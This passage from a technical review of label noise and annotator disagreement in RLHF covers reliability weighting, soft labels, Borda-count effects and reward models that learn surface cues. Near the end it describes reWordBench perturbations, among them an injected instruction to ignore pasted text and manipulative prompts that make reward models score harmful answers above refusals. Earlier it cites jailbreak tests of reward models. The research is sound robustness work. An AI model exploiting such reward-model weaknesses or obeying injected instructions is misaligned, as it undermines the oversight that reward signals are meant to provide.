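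Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, and the two highest figures are doubtful as error rates. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, about twice its number of pairs, which suggests that they marked each answer separately as good or bad. A good answer that lost to a better one would then count as bad, and Cleanlab could flag it even though the annotator had made no mistake. If 48% of SHP's labels were random errors, even a perfect model would disagree with 48% of them. But a table of published results in Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, includes a reward model that disagreed with only 26%.

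The derivation above shows that with enough data and flip rates below half, the best fit still has the right order. Memorising wrong labels is a danger when data is limited, as it is in practice. Pan and colleagues also make the stronger claim that ordinary training makes memorisation inevitable, which the derivation doesn't support. They flipped labels in the training data of three datasets, left the test data alone, and compared 17 methods. Ordinary training gave the largest squared errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it explained 64% of the variation in the test labels, against 77% for their own method, so at least some of the damage was avoidable.

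### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model on answer pairs kept out of training, measuring how often it scores the annotator's preferred answer higher. Errors in the test labels limit how high this accuracy can be.

Suppose that every pair has a correct label, and that each annotator independently gives it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

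p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 73%, typical of early RLHF papers, implies that p, the probability that a label is correct, is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would therefore match single labels only 84% of the time. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would match them 77% of the time, including the cases where it and the annotator are both wrong.

Reversing this calculation gives an estimate of a model's true accuracy, assuming its errors are independent of the annotators'. On HH-RLHF, annotators and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, which implies a p of about 0.755 if both groups were equally accurate. A reward model that matches 73% of the labels would then be right on about 95% of pairs, which is hard to believe. More likely, the model has also learned some of the annotators' shared biases, which raise its measured accuracy without making it better at judging quality.

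If the 73% instead comes from a mixture of clear pairs and pairs that annotators label at random, the ceiling is much lower, and extra votes do not raise it.

| Explanation for 73% agreement | Perfect model's accuracy against one label | Against a majority of three | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator is right 84% of the time on every pair | 84% | 93% | More votes per pair |
| 46% of pairs are clear and 54% are coin tosses | 73% | 73% | Recording ties or leaving those pairs out |

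The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected seem to fall between these extremes. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that split the annotators 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 agreed. If every annotator were right 84% of the time on every pair, an 11 to 11 split would occur about once in 5,000 pairs, so some pairs must be harder than others.

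Most of the disagreement was not random. Gooding and Mansoor report that using the most common choice among three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%, which would not happen if annotators had chosen at random on the disputed pairs. The researchers who designed the task agreed about 95% of the time after discussing the pairs. Some may have deferred to a colleague, but the discussions probably also brought up details that one of them had missed.

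### One score for annotators who want different things

Some disagreement between annotators comes from different values rather than mistakes or chance, and each annotator can be right by their own standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed.

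They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The table adapts an example from their proof, with three answers and three groups of annotators. The first three columns of numbers show how much each answer is worth to each group.

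| Answer | 60% of annotators | 30% of annotators | 10% of annotators | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Answer A has the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks B first, because B beats C more often than A does. Fitting the formula to these results puts B 0.15 points above A, which means the model predicts that 54% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. More labels would not correct the prediction, but A would rank first if annotators compared A with B twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

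This problem arises when hidden context affects some answers more than others, as it does here, where the annotators disagree about A but not about C. Random variation in judgments does not cause it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's value, the learned order matches the order of the average values.

No training method can reliably recover the average value annotators place on each answer from comparisons alone. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. Now suppose B is worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, so that A is better on average. In both cases half the annotators choose B, so the labels are identical and no method can use them to tell which answer is better on average.

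A comparison records which answer an annotator prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Because these users are the majority, training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though their preference is mild and the poorer minority strongly needs the information. Giving little weight to strong preferences can also be useful, because it stops a small group with extreme views from dominating the score. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that learning from annotators whose preferences differ in unrecorded ways requires preferences among three answers rather than two.

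Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context in HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together, then showed each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe and the other complied.

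| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was a compromise that preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. However, not all of its training labels came from humans, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They did this because, with the original labels, the model could infer from the prompt which standard applied, since the harmlessness pairs mostly had prompts that invited harm. The experiment shows what happens when the standard is hidden, but it probably overstates the problem in HH-RLHF itself.

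### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. Accuracy barely changed until they had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of that leaves 63%, which loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 79% leaves 55%, which is barely better than guessing. The 79% came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, whose labels were probably noisy. If a quarter of them were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would make 40% of them wrong.

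As the derivation suggests, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% when Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, but the preferred answer usually still scored higher. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) from 0.183 to 0.086. The models trained on the original labels had probably been overconfident, and the flips happened to correct this. A developer who checks only accuracy would notice neither the shift in probabilities nor the change in calibration.

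Gao, Alon and Metzler studied the effect of label noise on the trained policy rather than on the reward model's accuracy. They simulated annotators by using a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries or chatbot answers, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels. They trained a smaller language model directly on these labels with direct preference optimisation, and counted how often its outputs scored higher than the starting model's under the gold model.

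Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels were random. The accelerating loss fits the (1 − 2e)² rule, under which going from 40% to 45% noise removes three-quarters of the remaining information.

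Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of noise: random flips, errors that were more common when two answers had similar scores, and random errors in the scores themselves. At the same rate, all three did about equal harm, and they conclude that the rate of noise matters more than its type. This conclusion only covers errors without a consistent direction, because none of the simulated annotators favoured longer answers or missed a particular kind of mistake.

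### Training on pairs that annotators agree about

Flipping labels leaves the pairs unchanged, but real disagreement also depends on which pairs annotators see. Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from Stiennon and colleagues' human judgments of summaries. One set contained the pairs with the highest agreement, one the pairs with the lowest, one a balanced range of agreement levels, and one a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

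The balanced set produced the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor argue that pairs on which everyone agrees often differ in obvious ways, so the model learns little from them about finer distinctions.

The choice of pairs also affected which qualities the model captured. The researchers compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1:

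| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The balanced set did best on coherence and relevance but much worse than the random sample on factual consistency, so which set is most accurate depends on the quality a developer needs. The experiment also can't separate the effects of label noise and pair difficulty, because the low-agreement set had both noisier labels and harder pairs.

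Lin and colleagues reach a different conclusion on HH-RLHF. They trained an initial reward model and kept only the pairs whose two responses had a large gap in score, reasoning that a single label is more likely to match the true preference when that preference is strong. To check whether score gaps reflect agreement, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. All 12 judgments agreed on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest.

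They report that models trained on the selected pairs had higher "calibrated accuracy". This is the accuracy that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from a model's own score gaps, so it can rise simply because the model has become more confident. Training on pairs with large gaps should make a model more confident. Gooding and Mansoor measured accuracy against human labels, which is a more direct test, although their training sets were small.

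### Human and synthetic labels in control tasks

Much research on learning from preferences uses synthetic annotators, which are programs that always choose the behaviour with the higher true reward. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared such labels with judgments from people. The tasks were to teach a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run. Every 20,000 steps or so, the researchers showed people 200 pairs of clips for each task, collected 50 judgments of each pair, and used the majority choice as the label. Labelling stopped after ten rounds, at step 190,000, and the policies continued training until step 500,000.

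The table gives each policy's reward as a fraction of the reward earned by a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over each period.

| Task | Human labels, to step 190,000 | Synthetic labels, to step 190,000 | Human labels, after | Synthetic labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on human labels did about as well as policies trained on the program's labels until the last round of labelling, when the human-label policies fell behind. The early result is surprising because the labels often differed. In the first round, when the people and the program judged the same clips, they agreed on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The human labels still produced slightly better policies after 20,000 steps of training, with scores of 0.66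 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to ties. People could call two clips equally good, and often did when both showed aimless flailing. The program always picked one clip, even when the difference in reward was tiny. Its labels were always correct by that measure, but they gave the reward model a definite preference even when there was little to learn from the comparison.

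The later shortfall is harder to explain as noise. With 50 people per pair, random errors mostly cancel. If each person chose correctly only 60% of the time, the majority would still be right about 90% of the time. Agreement among the annotators also rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. The researchers suggest that people found it harder to guide the policy as its behaviour approached the goal, but agreement should have fallen if the judgments had simply become more difficult.

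People may instead have agreed on a standard that differed from the program's. In the standing task, where the gap in performance was largest, annotators came to agree on most pairs, yet their labels matched the program's less often than in the other two tasks. The policy that people trained to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times. Because Metcalf and colleagues measured success by the program's reward, any such difference counted against the human labels, even if people would have liked the resulting behaviour. Part of the shortfall may also have come from continuing to train for 310,000 steps without new labels.

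Selecting pairs by agreement didn't help much either. After the first round, the researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. The random pairs gave better policies than the high-agreement pairs for standing (0.66 against 0.55) and walking (0.87 against 0.56), and about equally good policies for running (1.01 against 1.08). The low-agreement pairs did worst in all three tasks, as they had in Gooding and Mansoor's experiment with summaries.

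## Should disagreement be filtered, weighted or modelled?

Developers who collect several judgments of each pair can filter, weight or model disagreement. Filtering means dropping contested pairs or keeping only the majority's choice, and it assumes that dissent carries no useful information. Weighting means counting each judgment according to how reliable the annotator seems, which assumes that every pair has a correct label that some annotators recognise better than others. Modelling means training the reward model to predict how annotators split, which assumes that the split is worth learning.

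### What filtering and majority votes discard

Filtering can remove a lot of data. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed the individual judgments behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which had previously been public only in combined form. They called a pair divergent if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight, which was true of 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref.

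The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators had disagreed, allowing several causes per pair. The most common cause was how long or detailed an answer should be (38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample). Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and requests with more than one reasonable interpretation for 20% and 22%. Errors in an answer played a part in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement looks like taste rather than carelessness, although nobody asked the annotators for their reasons and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (a kappa of just under 0.6).

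A majority vote keeps the contested pair but discards the size of the majority. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings on a five-point scale. It scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and 0.86 apart when most annotators called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34, almost as large as when they agreed.

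Developers can also filter out annotators instead of pairs, though Ghafouri and colleagues' experiment left open whether this improves the labels.

### Scoring annotators without an answer key

Weighting requires an estimate of each annotator's reliability, which seems to require knowing the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for medical records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their method has four steps:

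1. Guess the correct label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each annotator against the guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to annotators with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each annotator's accuracy is constant across pairs and that the two answers in a pair are equally likely to be the better one.

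| Votes | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 40 | 99% | 99% |
| Ana dissents | 14 | 65% | 12% |
| Ben dissents | 23 | 86% | 96% |
| Carl dissents | 23 | 86% | 96% |

Ana sides with the majority on 86 pairs, and Ben and Carl on 77 each. An accuracy of 86% gives odds of 6.1 to 1 that Ana is right, and 77% gives odds of 3.35 to 1 for each of the others. When Ana dissents, Ben and Carl's combined odds of 11.2 (3.35 × 3.35) outweigh hers, so the majority is probably right. But Ben and Carl sometimes matched the majority only because they agreed with each other. Re-scoring lowers Ana's accuracy to 84% and theirs to 71%, which makes the majority only 55% likely to be right when she dissents. The estimates eventually settle at 96% for Ana and 64% for the others, at which point her vote outweighs both of theirs.

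Ben and Carl each agree with Ana on 63 pairs but with each other on only 54. If their mistakes are independent, the best explanation is that Ana is usually right and Ben and Carl are often wrong. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes well over a hundred rounds to settle in this example.

The result can also be fragile. If Ben and Carl had agreed on 58 pairs instead of 54, with Ana's agreement rates unchanged, her estimated accuracy would be 82.5% and the model would narrowly favour the majority over her. The original agreement rates would also fit equally well if Ana were wrong 96% of the time and the others 64% of the time. Starting from the majority vote rules out this second solution only by assuming that annotators are usually right.

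The full method estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, which is a table of how often the annotator gives each label when a particular label is correct. The matrix can show, for instance, that someone calls too many pairs ties. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes annotators behave consistently and make independent errors given the true label. The method also ignores how hard each item is. GLAD, a later model described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time when β is 2, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.2.

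### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference data in July 2026. Their procedure, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), allows three labels for each pair: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. It estimates a confusion matrix for every annotator and the most probable label for every pair, then drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their accuracies on the three labels, so someone who always identifies the better answer but never calls a tie can score at most 0.67.

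RGPO then weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. Let P be the reliability-weighted share of votes for one answer, ignoring ties. The consistency of the pair is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The pair's training loss is multiplied by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), with λ normally set to 1. By this formula, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 3-to-1 split among equally reliable annotators 0.59, and an even split 0.50. The most contested pairs thus still count for more than half as much as the clearest ones.

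The researchers tested RGPO on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2. They added it to direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two variants, SimPO and IPO, and trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They did not train a separate reward model, so the results apply only to the trained language models. Two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measured how often an LLM judge preferred these models' answers to GPT-4's.

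RGPO raised 32 of the 36 win rates and lowered four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, but ten of those involved SimPO, which performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. Training with SimPO alone cut the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO, the win rate was 25.6%, still below where it started, although the model beat its starting point once the benchmark corrected for answer length. The paper lists a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the smaller gains would vary between training runs.

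To find out which part of RGPO helped, Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the Llama model with MultiPref and DPO:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| With consistency weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| With re-estimated labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| With both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels, which is partly a form of filtering. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under majority voting. It dropped the ties, so it trained on about 19% fewer pairs. This also explains why each pass through the data took 19% less time, which the researchers present as a gain in efficiency. They compared RGPO with a filter that removed judgments annotators had marked as uncertain, but this removed only 4% of judgments. A fairer comparison would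 have dropped as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those with the closest votes.

Another problem with the HelpSteer2 results is that the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one annotator, so all third ratings counted as the same person's. They argue that this still captures real differences, since the positions had different scoring patterns and reliability scores between 0.48 and 0.70. But pairs have different numbers of ratings, so later positions cover only some of the pairs, and the differences may come from the pairs rather than the people. MultiPref is the better test because it identifies its 227 annotators.

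### A consistent minority

The main objection to weighting is that people with an unusual but stable preference receive low reliability scores. Suppose ten annotators judge 100 pairs without making any mistakes, and three of them prefer short answers. All ten agree on 80 pairs, and the three take the opposite side on the other 20. Dawid and Skene's method still estimates an accuracy of 80% for the three and 100% for the other seven, and a probability close to 1 that the majority is right about the 20 contested pairs. RGPO would give those pairs about two-thirds of the weight of a unanimous pair, so the minority would weaken the training signal but never reverse it.

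Huang and colleagues reply that the "true" preference in their model is a statistical summary of conflicting judgments and need not be an objectively correct answer. That is a more modest claim, but an annotator's score still depends on matching the summary. They also claim that annotators who judge many ambiguous pairs aren't unfairly penalised. This is doubtful, because their method makes no allowance for how difficult a pair is to judge. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes the same limitation in Dawid and Skene's model.

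A stronger reply is that a consistent minority is sometimes consistently wrong. If the three annotators share a false belief about drug doses, their judgments should count for less. Developers cannot use reliability scores to tell a shared false belief from a difference in taste, but they can at least check whether low scores come from random errors. If the three annotators each made independent mistakes 20% of the time, any two of them would agree on 68% of pairs. The three in the example agree on all of them, which shows that they share a standard. Whether that standard is legitimate depends on what they are judging.

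### Training on the split

The simplest way to model disagreement is to replace the majority label with a soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. If q is the share who preferred answer A and d is A's score minus B's, the loss becomes

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d)).

With soft labels, a 3-to-2 vote gives a target gap of 0.41 between the two responses' scores, and a 4-to-1 vote gives a gap of 1.39. A majority label would push the scores apart without limit in both cases. Training on every vote as a separate example is equivalent to using soft labels, as long as each pair has the same number of votes. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model this way on MultiPref, its average confidence in its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs that annotators agreed about and from 66% to 58% on ties. They report that the model still did not separate divergent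 pairs from agreed ones, so most of the change was a general loss of confidence.

Another option is to subtract a margin m from the score gap before calculating the usual loss, as Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) do in *Beyond the Binary*. The loss becomes −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m). If k of n judgments favour the first answer, m is |k − n/2| / (n/2). Ten votes out of ten give a margin of 1, seven give 0.4 and five give 0. A unanimous pair therefore needs a wider gap than an evenly split one to reach the same loss. An evenly split pair gets the ordinary loss, which still pushes the scores apart, whereas a soft label of 50% would pull them together.

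Padmakumar and colleagues found collecting new votes too expensive, so they had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and used these synthetic votes to set the margins for training the reward model. They then asked three people to estimate, for 150 test pairs, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On questions with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The largest gain, from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM, was measured on only 25 pairs. The researchers warn that synthetic votes may misrepresent real groups of users and that their method doesn't settle how to treat minority views.

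Distributional reward models give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. One version outputs a mean and a variance, which represents how much annotators differ. If two answers have independent, normally distributed scores whose means differ by 1, 92% of annotators prefer the answer with the higher mean when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% do when both are 2. A developer could use the variance to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike, or to decide when the system should ask what the user wants.

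Zhang and colleagues tested how well such models recognise divergent pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divergent pair receives a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. Their models scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models. Both datasets record how strongly annotators preferred an answer, which matters because plain choices don't reveal strength of preference, as the hidden-context result showed.

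Developers can also give each annotator a parameter. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a number β for each annotator. With a gap of 1, an annotator whose β is 2 chooses the better-scoring answer 88% of the time, while one whose β is 0.5 does so 62% of the time. This is a form of weighting, because all annotators share the same scores and differ only in how closely they follow them. Someone who prefers short answers would look unreliable, as in Dawid and Skene's method. The formula also treats a person who judges code well and poetry badly as equally reliable on both.

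Personalised reward models avoid this by letting scores depend on information about the annotator. They need enough data about each person or group, and the developer must still decide whose scores to use when training a policy for everyone. Liu and colleagues regard this choice of target (an average, a subgroup's preference, an individual's preference or some compromise) as the central statistical problem.

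### Predicting disagreement with a language model

Most datasets have too few votes per pair to show how a population would split, so developers might ask a language model to estimate the split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using HelpSteer2 and four datasets about hate speech and emotions. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which were trained with verifiable rewards, to chat models trained on human feedback, across 60 set-ups that also varied the prompt and model size.

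On items that strongly divided annotators, the reasoning models were more accurate than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped. But the chat models did better when asked to think step by step than when they answered immediately in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was probably not the problem. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on questions with one right answer makes a model worse at representing several defensible answers. In a sample of 40 items, the reasoning models' output was mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. The R1 series dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

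None of the models did well on preference data. On the contested HelpSteer2 pairs, the chat models' estimates of the vote share were off by an average of 20 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 27 without, and the reasoning models' estimates were off by 24. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points, because Ni and colleagues had selected pairs on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. Small models trained on human votes were off by only 9 to 11 points. On a random sample of pairs, however, their predictions of which ones would divide annotators had almost no correlation with the actual disagreement (0.02 at most, compared with 0.23 for the best language model), so they had probably learned little more than to answer near 50%.

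These results also show that, in 95% of comparisons, asking a model directly what percentage of people would choose an answer tracked disagreement better than sampling the model's own judgment ten times. Padmakumar and colleagues set the margins for their synthetic votes by repeated sampling, so they may have used the weaker method.

### When is a minority judgment an error?

Whether to discard, discount or preserve a dissenting judgment depends on why the developer asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as a representative group entitled to help decide how the system behaves.

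Suppose four annotators choose one answer and a fifth chooses the other:

| Role | What the fifth judgment is | How to check the annotators | What the reward model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | A failure to predict what the designers want | Compare them with the designers' own labels | The majority label |
| Evidence about facts | Probably an error | Check their expertise and agreement | Usually the majority label |
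| Evidence about a community's views | A sign that some people disagree | Check that they represent the community | The share of votes |
| Authority | A vote | Check that the group is random and representative | Whatever a fair voting rule gives |

Dawid and Skene's method works best when annotations are evidence about facts, because there is a correct answer that some annotators know better than others. When annotators are meant to judge as the designers would, the designers can label a sample themselves and score the annotators against it. When annotators represent a community or hold authority, a low reliability score is no reason to give someone's labels less weight, and removing dissenters would defeat the purpose of asking a representative group.

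Coyne regards majority rule as the usual starting point when annotators have authority, especially if people who lose on one question can win on others. The three annotators who prefer short answers would lose every contested pair, so they have a stronger complaint. Coyne suggests that weighting votes by group may be appropriate in such cases.

Annotators may have different roles for different questions. Coyne would treat their answers as evidence of the facts when the question is the correct dose of a medicine, and as evidence of community standards when it is whether song lyrics are offensive. Annotators would have authority over whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, while its tone would be largely up to the designers. A single overall preference label mixes these questions. If the instructions don't say whose standard to apply, annotators may each choose a different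 one. Coyne suggests this could partly explain the low agreement rates in preference data, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgments for each quality and choosing annotators, instructions and voting rules to suit it. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne does not say how to decide this, but points out that a single preference label already weights the qualities implicitly.

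## Do reward models judge quality or surface features?

Current reward models judge both quality and surface features. They usually score a clearly better answer higher, but many reverse their ranking when the format or wording changes and the content stays the same. The problem starts in the preference data, which record the answer an annotator preferred but not the reason. If preferred answers tend to be longer or to contain bullet points, a reward model can lower its training loss by rewarding length or bullet points instead of quality.

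### How a reward model learns the wrong cue

Suppose every training pair contains a correct answer formatted as a list and a wrong answer in plain prose, and annotators always choose the correct one. Suppose also that the reward model's score is the sum of a bonus for correctness and a bonus for list formatting. The three reward models below fit this data equally well.

| Bonus for being correct | Bonus for a list | Loss on each training pair | Score gap between a correct answer in prose and a wrong list |
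|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | +2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.13 | −2 |

The score gap in each training pair is 2 in all three cases, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for the good model and the bad one. Training tends to favor whichever feature is easier to detect. Here that is the list, which is obvious from the layout, whereas checking a proof requires following the mathematics.

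*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only list formatting would fit these choices by giving the answer with a list a bonus of log(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64 points. Even if annotators cared only about quality, a model would predict their choices better with a bonus for lists unless it judged quality perfectly. With a small dataset, a model can also learn cues that accompany good answers only by chance.

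A small bonus for lists can decide a close comparison. If two answers differ only in formatting, the reward model ranks the list first every time, whether the bonus is 0.64 points or 0.06. Annotators who favor lists 65.5% of the time can therefore produce a model that favors them 100% of the time in such pairs.

### reWordBench: 28 changes that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested how far reward models depend on surface features. It started from RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and altered it in 28 ways that should not change which answer ranks higher.

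| Type of change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Ten quotation marks on each side of the text; spaces around punctuation; a random Twitter handle at the end; the better answer pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it |
| Natural noise | Paraphrases by a language model; repeated translation into Spanish and back; typing errors; letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets |
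| Changes for one subject | Renamed variables in Python code; the comment "# bad" after each line of the correct program; swapped answer formats in mathematics |

Another group of changes tests whether manipulative prompts make reward models score harmful answers above refusals.

The researchers tested ten of the top models on RewardBench. Seven were classifiers, which give each answer a score, with 3 billion to about 30 billion parameters. The other three were generative models, which read both answers and name the better one, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped substantially for both types and at all sizes, often to below the 50% expected from guessing. Adversarial changes usually caused the largest drops, but natural noise also caused large ones. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

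The clearest result is in mathematics. In every RewardBench mathematics item, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so the format must have decided the ranking of at least 22% of the pairs where the drop was largest. The remaining accuracy may come from mathematical judgment or from other style differences that the swap didn't change.

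Some of the other changes are less fair tests. One shifts every letter of the prompt two places along the alphabet, so a model may fail because it couldn't decipher the question. Paraphrasing can also change an answer's quality, and the researchers checked this by hand only on a small scale. Swapping the mathematics formats has neither problem.

### Training on paraphrases

To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues trained one to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. They used human ratings from HelpSteer2 and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each answer. The loss for an answer y with rating s and paraphrase y′ is

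(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The first term penalises errors in predicting the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. With α at 10, the value they used, a difference of 0.5 between the scores adds as much to the loss as missing the rating by 1.6 points.

The table compares this regularised model with a standard one trained on the same ratings. Chat Hard contains conversations whose answers differ subtly, and Reasoning covers code and mathematics.

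| Category | Standard: original | Standard: altered | Drop in points | Regularised: original | Regularised: altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
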